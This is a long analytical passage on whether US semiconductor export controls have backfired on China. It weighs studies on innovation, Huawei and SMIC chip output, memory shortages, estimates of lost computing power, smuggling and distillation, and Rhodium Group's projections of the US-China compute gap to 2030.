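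Some of the help came from the government rather than customers. In an earlier version of their paper, *Geopolitical Risk and Decoupling* (2024), Crosignani and colleagues cite work by Han, Jiang and Mei showing that China used subsidies for domestic innovation to blunt the controls.

The American suppliers stopped selling to the Chinese companies targeted by the controls, as the government intended, but also dropped other Chinese customers, probably for fear that these would pass the goods on. They didn't find new customers at home or in friendly countries over the next three years. When the government announced the controls, their share prices fell by 2.5 per cent relative to the market. The average supplier lost $857 million in market value, and all of them together lost $130 billion. *US firms pay price for Trump's China tariffs, export controls, study finds* (Seth, 2026) reports that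 a more recent survey, which covered tariffs as well as export controls, also found lost sales and little sign of production returning to the United States. The survey was by the US-China Business Council, which represents American companies that trade with China.

The American losses could narrow the gap between the two countries if they reduced research in the United States. Crosignani and colleagues found lower revenue, profits and employment, but no significant fall in capital spending. A fall in market value mainly reflects investors' expectations of lower profits, and a company can earn lower profits for years without cutting its research.

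Other countries seem to have replaced more of the lost American goods recently than they did after 2007. *The impact of the US-China chip ban on third parties* (Klement, 2026) reports a European Commission study in which American chip exports to China fell by 22 to 36 per cent while other countries sold China more. Klement concludes that the controls merely redirected American profits abroad. But dollar totals combine cheap chips with the most advanced equipment, so they can't show whether China replaced what it most needed.

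### French cotton and Chinese rare earths

Two episodes outside the present rivalry show more clearly what losing a foreign supplier can do. Economists call them natural experiments because they hit some places or industries harder than others for reasons unrelated to their prospects.

During the Napoleonic Wars, fighting at sea and Napoleon's ban on British goods disrupted trade between Britain and France. British traders smuggled goods in through southern Europe, so northern France was far more protected from British cotton yarn than the south. A 2018 study by the economist Réka Juhász, which Liu and colleagues cite as a precedent, found that the better-protected regions installed more spinning machines. Those regions still did more mechanised spinning long after the war, and had higher industrial output per person until the second half of the nineteenth century.

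This is the best evidence that a protected home market can build a lasting industry. But the wartime disruption protected French spinners from British yarn, and they already had access to spinning machines. Chinese chip designers are in a similar position when Nvidia can't sell to their customers, but Chinese chip factories face a different problem because the United States has also restricted their access to chipmaking machines.

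Juhász also compared regions with one another, so her finding that the north pulled ahead of the south doesn't show whether France as a whole mechanised sooner than it would have in peacetime. Meanwhile, French weavers and their customers paid more for yarn.

In the other episode, China imposed the controls. Rare earths are 17 metals that manufacturers use in magnets, lasers and electronics. In 2010, China mined nearly all of the world's supply, and it sharply cut its export quotas during a dispute with Japan over the Senkaku Islands. Alfaro and colleagues (2025) found that industries that depend heavily on rare earths responded with a surge of innovation outside China, and exported more. Liu and colleagues add that the cuts led to new sources of supply.

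But other countries still depended on China fifteen years later. China ended the quotas in 2015 after losing a case at the World Trade Organization. Prices had already fallen, and the main American rare earth mining company went bankrupt that year. When China restricted rare earths again in 2025, some car factories abroad had to stop production. Manufacturers had found ways to use less of these materials, but there were still too few mines and refineries outside China. The episode suggests that a target's determination can fade once the supplier starts selling again, which is one argument for letting China buy some American chips.

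### Companies that target "chokepoints"

Chinese officials call a technology a chokepoint if a foreign government could cripple Chinese industry by withholding it. In 2018, after American sanctions nearly shut down the telecoms company ZTE, Chinese state media listed 35 of these chokepoints. Press reports in September 2026 said American controls had helped China remove such chokepoints.

TechRadar's *US export controls actually helped China iron out tech supply chain 'chokepoints'* bases its claim on a Morgan Stanley analysis reported by the South China Morning Post. The bank looked at 229 companies that went public on Shanghai's Star Market between 2022 and 2026. The share working on supply chain chokepoints rose from fewer than one in ten in 2022 to around one in five in 2026, and nearly all of those in 2026 had close links to the chip industry. The bank also estimated that the share contributing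 to self-sufficiency more broadly rose from 41 to about 60 per cent.

This is good evidence that investors' money is going into replacing foreign chip technology, but it doesn't establish what the controls caused. The analysis has no comparison group, and the companies may predate the 2022 controls, because companies usually take years to go public. The Chinese government also created the Star Market to finance advanced technology, and in 2024 its regulators promised priority to companies with breakthroughs in key technologies. The proportion could have risen for that reason, even if the number of these companies had not.

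A company that tries to remove a chokepoint may also fail. TechRadar suggests that China might no longer need American hardware even if the restrictions ended overnight. A count of share offerings doesn't support that claim, because it doesn't measure how good the companies' products are or how many they can make.

### Why the results conflict

Much of the disagreement between the main studies comes from differences in how severe the controls were. A moderate shortage may encourage a company to innovate, but a severe one leaves it without the money or staff to do so. The importers that Liu and colleagues studied lost some of their inputs but could still buy other American goods and work with American inventors. Their sales fell by about 3 per cent, so they could afford more research. Companies on the Entity List lost most of their access to American suppliers, and those in Albertson and colleagues'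 sample lost more than half of their revenue.

However, Albertson and colleagues cite four papers from 2024 and 2025 that report gains in innovation performance, patent filing or R&D intensity even among companies on the list. R&D intensity usually means research spending divided by revenue, so it can rise without any extra research. If a company's revenue falls by 58 per cent and its research budget stays the same, its R&D intensity rises by 138 per cent.

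Studies that count patents can disagree because they count different ones. Liu and colleagues included utility models, a weaker type of Chinese patent that doesn't go through full examination, while Cao and colleagues left them out. For many years, Chinese local governments also paid companies to file patents, so a company could respond to a crisis, or to a new subsidy, with many minor applications. Such applications can't fully explain what happened after 2007, since Liu and colleagues also found an increase in full patents that the authorities later granted.

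Patent counts may understate the research done by companies on the Entity List. Patent applications are public, and a company that has just learned that the US government is watching it has a reason to keep its inventions secret. Foreign inventors may also cite its patents less once they stop working with it, which would make its research look worse even if the research had not changed. Some of the decline that Cao and colleagues measured could therefore reflect secrecy and fewer foreign citations rather than weaker research.

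Patents also can't show whether anyone can make the product. A chipmaker needs very pure chemicals, machines that place patterns with nanometre accuracy, and engineers who can work out why most of a batch failed. A company can patent an idea for such a machine years before it has one that runs reliably in a factory. None of these studies measured whether Chinese suppliers' products matched the American ones in quality or price.

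Liu and colleagues' result probably applies better to ordinary industrial goods than to the equipment that is hardest to replace. Most of the 59 controlled categories were broad classes of goods, and importers could still buy some of them from other countries. Only ASML makes the extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines that print the most advanced chips, and China has never been able to buy one legally. Cao and colleagues' finding that companies suffered more in fields where China was further behind is consistent with this, although their study doesn't include those machines.

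### From patents to a frontier AI model

If Liu and colleagues' 49 per cent increase in research spending is accurate, and progress rises with the square root of spending, the importers would have advanced 22 per cent faster. A program halted by pressure for two years would have to advance 25 per cent faster over the next eight to reach where it would otherwise have been after ten, so even this large response would not quite be enough. The calculation also leaves out the continuing loss of more than half of the importers' foreign supply of controlled goods, which would slow them further.

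Frontier AI depends on things these studies didn't measure, such as how many advanced chips a country has, how much memory it can attach to them, and how well its researchers use them. A country could add a thousand patents on industrial sensors without getting any closer to a better AI model, and a reliable machine for printing advanced chips could help far more while barely changing its patent count.

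The studies also mostly cover an earlier period. The data from Liu and colleagues end in 2013, and those from Cao and colleagues end before the chip rules of October 2022. Albertson and colleagues have company accounts up to 2024, but they needed three years of accounts after a company was added to the list, so they left out most of the recent additions, including more than 300 Chinese companies added in 2024.

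More fundamentally, difference-in-differences cancels out anything that affects listed and unlisted companies equally. After the United States cut off ZTE in 2018 and Huawei in 2019, the Chinese government began a national effort to find and remove chokepoints, which could help companies whether or not they were on the list. If that effort sped up the whole industry, the controls would have backfired, but comparing the two groups would not show it. The comparison would also not show damage that spread evenly through the industry.

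A better study would compare Chinese AI developers that had stockpiled Nvidia chips before October 2022 with similar developers that had not. It would show how much a chip shortage slows a developer, but not how fast Chinese chipmaking would have grown without the controls, because there is no comparable country that could keep buying the chips.

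## China's chips and computing power since 2022

No country is similar enough to China to serve as a comparison, so the best remaining approach is to measure what Chinese companies make and own, and estimate what they would have had if the United States had kept selling to them. China makes many more AI chips than it did in 2022, but it has much less computing power than it could probably have bought. Its best AI models have still stayed within months of the best American ones.

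### Huawei's output against Nvidia's

Huawei designs China's leading AI chips, the Ascend series. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks computing power, compares them with Nvidia's chips by converting both into the equivalent number of H100s, a chip that Nvidia began shipping in 2022. The table gives Epoch AI's estimates for 2026.

| | Huawei | Nvidia |
|---|---|---|
| Chip compared | Ascend 950 | B300 |
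| Peak speed at 4-bit arithmetic | 2 petaflops | 13.5 petaflops |
| Memory bandwidth | up to 4 terabytes a second | 8 terabytes a second |
| Likely price | about $20,000 | about $40,000 |
| AI chips of all types in 2026 | 1.5 million | 5.9 million |
| Total in H100-equivalents | 0.88 million | 23 million |

Huawei makes about a quarter as many chips as Nvidia, each with about a seventh of the computing power, so its total is less than 4 per cent of Nvidia's. The upper end of Epoch's uncertainty range is 6 per cent.

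Huawei does better on some other measures. Its chip moves about as much data per dollar as Nvidia's, which matters more than arithmetic speed for much of the work of running a trained model. Huawei also connects more chips into one system, up to 8,192 in the version due at the end of 2026, compared with 72 in Nvidia's standard rack. But in a system that size, data has to cross shared and possibly congested links to reach distant chips, and Huawei has not published figures showing how well this works.

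Estimates of Chinese output have been far too low before. In 2025 the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, told Congress that Huawei would make only 200,000 AI chips that year. The historian Chris Miller used the same figure in AI Frontiers' *How US Export Controls Have (and Haven't) Curbed Chinese AI* (2025). Epoch now estimates that Huawei made 800,000. Even if Epoch's estimate for 2026 were also a quarter of the true figure, Huawei would produce only about 15 per cent as much computing power as Nvidia.

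In September 2026, Huawei brought forward the training version of its next Ascend chip by nine months while admitting that chip supply could not keep up, according to Peddie (2026, *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again*).

### Making chips without the best machines

Huawei increasingly relies on SMIC, China's leading contract chipmaker, which has never had an extreme-ultraviolet lithography machine. SMIC's older machines use longer-wavelength light, so they must expose the same layer several times to draw fine lines. This takes longer and allows more mistakes. Epoch reports that SMIC's best process in mass production fits 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, about half as many as the process that Taiwan's TSMC uses for Nvidia's newest chips.

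According to the Asia Society, an American policy institute, SMIC's most advanced process costs an estimated 40 to 50 per cent more than TSMC's equivalent and reportedly has about a third of the yield, the share of chips that work. If the higher cost is per wafer, the disc of silicon that a factory cuts into chips, each working chip costs more than four times as much as one from TSMC.

Yield depends heavily on size, because a larger piece of silicon is more likely to contain a defect. If defects fall at random with density $D$, the share of pieces of area $A$ that have none is

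$$Y = e^{-AD}$$

Huawei's leading chip of 2025 contained two main pieces of silicon of about 665 square millimetres each, while the Ascend 950 contains two of about 400. With 0.3 defects per square centimetre, a figure invented for illustration, the smaller size would raise the yield (the share of pieces that work) from 14 to 30 per cent, but each chip has 40 per cent less silicon for calculations.

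Huawei could use larger chips in 2025 partly because TSMC had made many of them. Chris Miller writes that a shell company working with Huawei illegally bought more than 2 million from TSMC before the supply ended in 2024. Counting such chips as domestic output therefore exaggerates what Chinese factories can produce.

SMIC's total capacity rose by about a tenth in the year to September 2026, to 1.12 million wafers a month in eight-inch equivalents, according to *US signals tighter chip curbs as China advances domestic alternatives* (Tao, 2026), an article in the state-run Global Times. This total includes capacity for older types of chip, so it is a poor guide to how many AI processors SMIC can make.

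### Chinese chipmaking tools

Controls on chipmaking tools predate the AI chip rules of October 2022. In 2018 the United States began pressing the Netherlands not to sell SMIC an extreme-ultraviolet machine, which SMIC would otherwise have received in 2019. Chris Miller argues that with that machine, SMIC would have gone on to buy many more and become the world's second-largest producer of advanced AI chips, behind TSMC. The ban probably did hold SMIC back, but his claim that it would have ranked second is a guess, since Samsung and Intel had these machines and still struggled to match TSMC.

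SMIC had already made 7-nanometre chips by July 2022, three months before the United States introduced its October 2022 export controls. The 7-nanometre SMIC processor in a phone Huawei released in 2023 therefore does not prove that the controls backfired, although many commentators took it as proof.

The tool controls brought Chinese toolmakers customers. According to CSIS's *China’s Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls*, they had 10 to 15 per cent of their home market before the controls tightened, despite years of state support. Their share rose to 25 per cent in 2024 and 35 per cent in 2025, above the government's target of 30 per cent. In etching and thin-film deposition, two of the main steps in chipmaking, it reached 40 per cent. Most of these machines probably went to factories making older types of chip.

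China is much further behind in lithography. CSIS reports that a team of former ASML engineers has built a prototype extreme-ultraviolet machine in a secure laboratory in Shenzhen, partly from old ASML components. Epoch doesn't expect Chinese machines of this kind to be ready for use until after 2030.

Whether the Dutch ban on selling extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) machines to China counts as backfiring depends on the capability. China may well build its own EUV machine sooner because of the ban, since it would have had less reason to build one if it could buy ASML's. But with an imported machine, SMIC could probably have been making chips with EUV in the early 2020s. The ban could therefore speed up Chinese lithography and still delay Chinese AI chips by a decade.

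### The shortage of high-bandwidth memory

Memory currently limits Huawei's output more than processors do. Samsung and SK Hynix of South Korea used to supply most of the high-bandwidth memory in Huawei's chips, and Chinese firms stockpiled more than 10 million stacks before the United States restricted exports to China in December 2024. Epoch expects that stockpile to run out in 2026. It estimates that Huawei's chips for that year use the following memory.

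| Chip | Units in 2026 | Memory |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | A slower type, probably Chinese |
| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | Stockpiled or smuggled high-bandwidth memory |
| Ascend 950DT | 240,000 | Chinese high-bandwidth memory |
| Ascend 950DT | 80,000 | Smuggled high-bandwidth memory |

Only about one chip in six has Chinese high-bandwidth memory. Half of the chips use a substitute with less than half the bandwidth. This substitute is better suited to running a model while it reads a user's prompt than while it writes the reply.

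In Epoch's model, CXMT, China's largest memory maker, expands its capacity for high-bandwidth memory (HBM) from 5,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025 to 30,000 a year later. But new capacity takes months to yield finished chips. Downing (2026), in *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM*, reports that no Chinese company was making HBM in volume by late November 2026, and that Huawei had not named the source of the HBM it was shipping. Meanwhile, China's ordinary memory business was having a record year.

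Huawei's 2025 chip sales are thus a poor measure of what it can make by itself. Stockpiling delayed the effect of the memory controls by more than a year, so assessments based on 2025 output will make those controls look weaker than they are.

### What Beijing had planned before 2022

China set up its national chip fund in 2014, eight years before the October 2022 export controls. The next year it launched Made in China 2025, which aimed for domestic companies to supply 70 per cent of the country's chips by 2025. CSIS reports that they supplied about 30 per cent. FDD (2025), a Washington think tank that favours strict controls, cites the fund as proof that the controls did not cause China's chip drive.

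The size of China's state chip fund gives a rough test of how much the export controls added. The fund raised about 139 billion yuan in 2014 and 204 billion in 2019. If the third round had grown by the same proportion, it would have raised about 300 billion. In 2024 the government put in 344 billion yuan (roughly $47.5 billion, according to the Daily Caller News Foundation), about 15 per cent more than that trend would predict.

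That comparison may understate the effect of American pressure, because the fund's second round came months after the United States put Huawei on its Entity List in May 2019 and was probably partly a response to it. The fund is also only one source of money. Estimates put total public support at about $150 billion, though The Cipher Brief's *Export Controls Backfire* counts money committed up to 2030. It also reports that spending on chipmaking equipment rose by more than 53 per cent in early 2025, while overall chip investment fell slightly.

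Huawei's AI chips also predate the controls. The company announced the Ascend 910 in 2018, before the United States added it to the Entity List, and ITIF notes that TSMC made the chip. Another American rule cut Huawei off from TSMC in 2020, so the company had to find a Chinese manufacturer. The pressure therefore explains why SMIC makes Huawei's AI chips, but it doesn't explain Huawei's decision to design them.

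CSIS also reports that China's chip output fell by 9.8 per cent in 2022, after several years of growth. The October rules can't have caused much of that, since they applied for less than three months of the year. Demand for phones and computers had slumped, and Chinese cities were still imposing pandemic lockdowns.

### Customers who preferred Nvidia

The biggest change after 2022 was in who would buy Chinese chips. CSIS argues that the government had pressed companies to use them for decades, with disappointing results, because foreign chips were better. After the export controls, companies that relied on Nvidia risked losing their supply, so they bought from Huawei as insurance. This brought Huawei orders that subsidies had failed to bring.

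Orders also improve a product because customers find its faults. Nvidia's CUDA software is good partly because demanding customers have done this for years, while Huawei's equivalent, CANN, had few such customers. Epoch describes a possible cycle in which AI developers who can't get Nvidia chips push Huawei's Ascend chips to their limits, Huawei fixes the problems they find, and the better chips attract more developers. Epoch thinks this cycle has barely begun.

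The market figures show a large shift, though they use different methods and periods.

- Nvidia's share of the Chinese market fell below 60 per cent as Chinese companies delivered 1.65 million AI chips (Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia market share in China falls to less than 60 percent*).
- CSIS quotes a forecast that Chinese companies would have half the market in 2026.
- Huawei expected its revenue from AI chips to rise from $7.5 billion in 2025 to $12 billion in 2026, according to a Financial Times report in Tom's Hardware's *Huawei could seize China’s AI chip crown in 2026*.
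- Forkast puts Nvidia's remaining share at just 8 per cent.

These all measure self-sufficiency. Nvidia's share would have fallen even if Huawei had sold no more chips than before, because Nvidia was selling fewer.

Many Chinese companies still choose Nvidia chips when they can. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* predicts that Chinese developers will prefer Western chips for training for at least the next few years, because the software for Chinese chips is unstable and badly documented. Tom's Hardware's *China's homegrown silicon suppliers gain traction as Nvidia struggles* finds that Chinese chips are now serious competitors for running models but not for training them.

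Switching from Nvidia's chips to Huawei's slowed DeepSeek, a leading Chinese developer, at least in the short run. The company tried to train its R2 model on Huawei's Ascend chips but never completed a training run, even with help from Huawei's engineers, and went back to Nvidia. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* also reports that using Huawei's chips delayed DeepSeek's next model.

### Beijing's own limits on American chips

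Since 2025, China has turned down some chips the United States was willing to sell. After H20 sales resumed that summer, Chinese regulators banned purchases of the H20 and another Nvidia chip weakened for China, the RTX Pro 6000D, according to IFP, a Washington think tank. When President Trump allowed sales of the much stronger H200, the Chinese government encouraged companies to avoid American chips "unless absolutely necessary", CSIS reports. In May 2026, the United States approved H200 sales to ten large Chinese companies, including Alibaba and ByteDance, but Forkast found that the deals were stalled, awaiting Chinese clearance. By November, Tao reported that shipments of the generation of Nvidia chips that includes the H200 had halted.

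Lawfare infers that China is not racing to build the most powerful AI it can, since a country doing that would not refuse the better chip. The refusal would also make sense if China's leaders think the United States may stop selling again and are accepting weaker models now in return for a supply of chips that nobody can cut off.

China did not limit purchases of Nvidia chips before the controls, so the controls probably helped cause the later limits. If so, the computing power China has refused counts among its losses from American pressure, even though Beijing made the final decision. The refusal is also strong evidence that the pressure made the government more determined.

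IFP thinks that selling freely to China again would do little to reverse the country's shift to domestic chips, because Beijing would still reserve customers for Huawei and because Huawei can't make enough chips to meet demand. The supply argument is convincing for now, because while Huawei sells every chip it can make, an imported H200 adds to China's computing power without taking an order from Huawei. The Asia Society adds that imports could free some of Huawei's Ascend chips for export.

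This would change once CXMT makes enough memory for Huawei to have chips left over. Renewed sales could then take customers from Huawei, if Beijing allowed them. Well before then, the sales might slow improvements to Huawei's software, because a developer with enough H200s has little reason to spend months finding bugs in CANN.

### How much computing power China lost

China has a small share of the world's AI computing power. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that since 2022 about 72 per cent of it has ended up in the United States and about 10 per cent in China, including Chinese-made chips. Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has an estimated 7 per cent of the capacity of the largest American one. Epoch's estimates of smuggling imply that all of China had roughly 2 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. Epoch's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* puts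 the figure for Google alone at about 5 million.

China's total computing power has still grown fast. The computing power of AI chips sold worldwide has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI, so a country with a constant share of sales buys about 2.5 times as much each year as the year before. China's total can therefore grow rapidly yet be far smaller than it would otherwise have been.

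The loss depends on what China would have bought without the controls. Before the United States tightened its rules in October 2023, China and a few smaller markets provided 20 to 25 per cent of Nvidia's data-centre revenue. We therefore assume that China would have bought a fifth of Nvidia's output, and the table compares this with generous estimates of what China gets under the controls.

| | Millions of H100-equivalents in 2026 |
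|---|---|
| Huawei | 0.88 |
| Other Chinese designers, if they match Huawei | 0.88 |
| Smuggled chips, at the estimated 2025 rate | 0.48 |
| Total under the controls | 2.24 |
| A fifth of Nvidia's output | 4.60 |

On these figures, the controls cut the computing power China could add in 2026 by about half. This estimate assumes that China would have made no AI chips without the controls. That assumption is far too favourable to the backfire argument, because Huawei already had the Ascend.

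The fifth assumption is the weakest. American companies have greatly increased their spending on AI since 2023, so China's share of Nvidia's sales might have fallen even without the controls. If China would have bought less than about 10 per cent of Nvidia's output without them, the generous version of the comparison shows no loss. That threshold falls to about 6 per cent if half of the Chinese chips would have been made anyway. The table also leaves out any H200s that reached China legally in 2026. China's demand for smuggled chips suggests that it would have bought well over these shares, but nobody can confirm this.

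Chinese buyers also paid more for computing power. Epoch reports that they imported almost $18 billion worth of H20s before the 2025 ban, equal to about 220,000 H100s in arithmetic speed. That is around $80,000 per H100-equivalent, when an H100 cost perhaps $30,000. The H20 has fast memory, so it was better value for running models than this comparison implies, but it was expensive for training.

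The calculation covers only one year, so it doesn't show whether the customers Huawei gained will make Chinese output in the 2030s larger than it would otherwise have been. It also leaves out the effect of the tool controls. If SMIC had been able to buy the best machines, China would probably have had more domestic chips as well as more imported ones.

### The gap between Chinese and American models

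Chinese models have done much better than the difference in chips would suggest. In ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026), analysts at Bloomberg Intelligence put the performance gap between US and Chinese models at 6 per cent in June 2026, down from 9 per cent in May and an average of 10 to 15 per cent over the previous year. By October it was around 3 per cent, according to *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) in the state-run newspaper China Daily.

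The percentage gap in test scores can shrink even if China is not catching up, because scores rise more slowly as they approach the maximum. A follower that stays exactly six months behind will therefore appear to close the gap. The scores below are invented.

| | Leader's score | Follower's score | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 60 | 40 | 33% |
| After 6 months | 75 | 60 | 20% |
| After 12 months | 85 | 75 | 12% |
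| After 18 months | 91 | 85 | 7% |

The American lead in months is a better measure, although it is harder to estimate. Parekh (2026), in the newsletter *AI*, estimates that before the latest restrictions the lead was three to six months, and expects it to grow to nine. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, also gives nine months as the possible upper end.

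Chinese developers have partly made up for a lack of chips by using them more efficiently. DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 Nvidia H800s, which Nvidia had slowed down to satisfy the 2022 rules. To work around the slow connections between chips, its engineers wrote low-level code that they would hardly have needed with the unrestricted version. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* says scarcity probably prompted many of the efficiency methods that Chinese companies have openly released. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (2026) also connects the restrictions with compute-efficient models and better software, but finds that the restrictions made AI development in China more costly and uncertain.

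The controls backfired only if the extra efficiency outweighed the lost chips. A developer whose computing power is halved must get twice as much from each chip as it otherwise would have to break even, and it would have sought some of those savings anyway to cut costs. American developers can also read DeepSeek's papers and use the same methods on many more chips. Efficiency is a good explanation of why the controls hurt Chinese models less than expected, but the evidence that it left them better off is much weaker.

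Shortages are more visible when companies try to serve many users. DeepSeek had to restrict access to its models after releasing R1 in January 2025. The Asia Society reports that Zhipu, another Chinese developer, cut new sign-ups for its coding product to 20 per cent of their previous daily level after releasing GLM-4.7. But some of the scarcity comes from domestic mismanagement. Chris Miller cites media reports that as many as 80 per cent of China's AI chips may be unused, many of them in data centres that state-owned companies run badly. He suggests, though he admits the evidence is weak, that the controls worsened the problem by encouraging such companies to buy chips for political reasons.

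### Smuggling, rented chips and distillation

The models are also a poor test of the controls because Chinese developers have had three ways around them.

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, about a third of the country's computing power. The figure combines an estimate based on chips that went missing abroad with one based on the black market inside China. It could be as low as 290,000 or as high as 1.6 million because nobody knows how much smuggling goes undetected. Public allegations alone cover almost 300,000. Customs records also hint at smuggling, since China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China.

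Chinese companies also rented Nvidia chips in data centres abroad, which was generally legal until November 2026. Epoch's figures for smuggling and for China's own stock exclude these chips, so Chinese developers had more computing power than those figures show.

Through distillation, a developer can train its model on the outputs of a better one, which is much cheaper than developing the same abilities from scratch. US agencies have accused six Chinese companies of doing this with American models, though analysts quoted in *Chinese AI labs are tightening the gap with the US* (Osmonbekov, 2026) say it isn't the only explanation for the companies' progress. A company that distills the leader's models can stay close behind with far fewer chips, but it will struggle to overtake the leader.

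These leaks weaken the evidence that both sides draw from good Chinese models. Many of the chips were American, so the models don't prove that chip controls are useless or that China's own chips are adequate. SemiAnalysis found that DeepSeek was still serving most of its output on Western hardware.

In November 2026 the United States and its AI companies acted against all three routes at once, which should make the next year or two a better test. Tao cites a CNBC report that tighter access to Nvidia chips and efforts to limit distillation could widen the gap between the best Chinese and American models through 2027. A wider gap would suggest that Chinese developers had depended on these routes, but it would not show how much of the difference came from losing chips and how much from losing distillation.

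Chinese commentators have also acknowledged the difficulty. Xiang Ligang, a telecoms analyst whom Tao quotes, said the gap between the best Chinese and American models "could persist for quite some time". He named advanced lithography as a remaining bottleneck, but thought China could match or beat the United States at making AI cheap and widely available. Such criticism is unusual in Chinese state media, which makes it more credible.

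### What the executives say

Three executives have become witnesses in this argument, and each has a commercial interest in it.

Xu Zhijun, one of Huawei's rotating chairmen, said in 2026 that the 2019 listing had unintentionally strengthened China's chip industry (ChinaTechNews' *Huawei chairman says US sanctions unintentionally triggered China's massive semiconductor supply chain* (2026)). ServerNews' *Глава Huawei* (2026) reports that he later said Huawei's Ascend chips were outselling Nvidia's in China. Huawei benefits from state support for self-sufficiency and from a market closed to Nvidia, so it has an interest in presenting the sanctions as a failure and itself as the answer. Xu is well placed to know how many suppliers and designs Huawei has developed since 2019, but he can't know how many chips Huawei would have produced by now if TSMC had kept manufacturing them.

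DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that money had never been his company's problem and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem". His testimony is probably the most useful of the three, at least about the short term, because it contradicts the official message that China can manage without American technology and is supported by DeepSeek's failed training run on Ascend chips. Liang may still have reason to overstate the problem, since he would like to buy more Nvidia chips and a shortage is a convenient excuse for any developer that falls behind.

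Nvidia's Jensen Huang argued for years that the controls were futile. According to the Internet Governance Project's *Running a race looking backwards* (2026), he believes that China can use its other advantages to assemble enough computing power anyway. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* reports that he and his allies also argued that tighter controls would speed up Chinese self-reliance and waste a chance to keep China dependent on American chips. Nvidia expected to lose $5.5 billion from the 2025 restrictions on the H20 alone, so Huang had an obvious reason to oppose the controls. His arguments are also hard to reconcile, because selling China more chips won't make it dependent if it can easily do without Nvidia. Huang resigned in November 2026, during a scandal involving Megaspeed, a Singapore company under investigation for supplying American computing power to Chinese customers.

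### Backfire or delay?

CSIS makes the best case that the export controls backfired. Chinese planners had spent heavily since 2014 without persuading Chinese companies to buy local chips and tools, but the controls led them to do so within a few years. CSIS accepts that the controls limited China's access to the most advanced technology and slowed its use of large models. It expects China's chip industry, now with loyal customers, to outlast the temporary US advantage.

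Brookings' *How overly aggressive bans on AI chip exports to China can backfire* (2025) extends the argument to markets outside China. Huawei already sells phones and network equipment across Latin America, the Middle East and Africa. If its AI chips became nearly as good as Nvidia's, those customers might choose Huawei for their data centres too. But Huawei has to supply China first. When Chris Miller looked for Huawei's Ascend AI chips outside China in 2025, he found one announced deal, for 3,000 chips in Malaysia, which the Malaysian government later retracted.

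The Asia Society replies that the controls were meant to make Chinese companies use worse chips. It argues that these companies have to train and run their models on expensive, scarce hardware during the years when AI is growing fastest, and that the self-sufficiency critics point to is Chinese companies making do with that hardware. Chris Miller thinks the controls on chipmaking tools badly damaged Chinese chipmaking, but that the controls on chips had not seriously slowed Chinese models by mid-2025.

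Both sides may be right about the part they emphasise, since Huawei would have fewer customers without chip controls and better factories without tool controls. Withholding chips while selling the tools would be the combination most likely to backfire, because Chinese chipmakers would then have both a protected market and the means to serve it. In 2025 and 2026 the United States came closer to the opposite, offering China better chips while withholding the most advanced tools. But Beijing refused many of those chips, so Huawei still had a protected market, though it lacked the machines and memory to supply it fully.

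## Projections of the computing gap under tight and loose controls

The estimate that export controls halved China's new computing power covers only 2026. To judge whether the controls will have backfired by 2030, analysts must project how many chips each country will have under different American policies. On 2 December 2026, Rhodium Group, a research firm that studies China's economy, published projections well suited to this question because they vary American policy and the success of Chinese chipmaking separately. The projections give little support to the claim that tight controls will backfire by 2030, but leave open what happens afterwards.

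### How analysts project the gap

A projection starts with the AI chips each country already has. For every later year, it adds new chips and removes those that fail or become too old to be worth running. China gets new chips from its own factories, legal imports and smugglers, and its companies also rent chips abroad. The gap, written as 5x or 10x, is then roughly

$$\frac{\text{computing power in the US}}{\text{computing power in China}+\text{what Chinese companies rent elsewhere}}$$

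Even the present gap is uncertain. The writer Dan Wang puts it at roughly 7x in Freedom Frequency's *America and China*, while Parrack (2026) uses 9x in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, an analysis for the research group Forethought.

One reason is that nobody can measure smuggling directly. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) infers it from trade records. The value of the servers China records importing from Taiwan is 75 times the value Taiwan records exporting to China. Part of the difference isn't smuggling, because China records where goods were made and Taiwan records where it first shipped them. But the servers that reached China through Malaysia and Indonesia cost an average of $350,000 to $450,000 each, which suggests that many contained AI chips. The paper concludes that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips have ended up in China. That is enough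 power for about a million H100s, each of which draws about 1.4 kilowatts including its server and cooling.

Errors about today's chips matter less in a projection for 2030. If the computing power sold each year keeps growing 2.5-fold, as it has recently, chips less than a year old will provide about 60 per cent of the total. The 2030 figure therefore depends mainly on what China can make or buy in 2029 and 2030, partly from factories that don't exist yet.

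### Rhodium's scenarios

In the tight scenario, the United States enforces its limits on smuggling and rented chips and withdraws the licences for H200 sales. This doubles the gap from 6x to 12x in 2027. In the loose scenario, President Trump makes deals with China, and Chinese companies rent American chips through the big American cloud companies. The gap still peaks at 7x in 2027, then narrows. The figures for 2030 depend on whether China expands its own chip production.

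| | 2027 | 2030, weak expansion | 2030, successful expansion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tight controls | 12x | 17x | 5x |
| Loose controls | 7x | 5x | 3x |

The two scenarios may measure the gap slightly differently. For the loose scenario, Rhodium Group compares the computing power in the United States with everything available to Chinese firms. For the tight one, its summary refers only to the "US-China compute gap". If that excludes rented chips, including them would change the 2030 figures little, because strict enforcement would have ended most of the renting. The summary is also unclear about whether 6x is the gap today or the gap that present policy would produce in 2027, so it is safer to compare 12x with 7x for 2027.

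Chips that Chinese companies rent inside the United States are a bigger problem, because they count toward both countries' totals. Suppose the United States has 100 units of computing power and Chinese firms have 20, including 14 of the American units that they rent. The gap is 5x by this definition, but American users have only 86 units, or 4.3 times as much as the Chinese firms. The loose scenario may therefore look better for the United States than it is.

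### If the controls get all the credit

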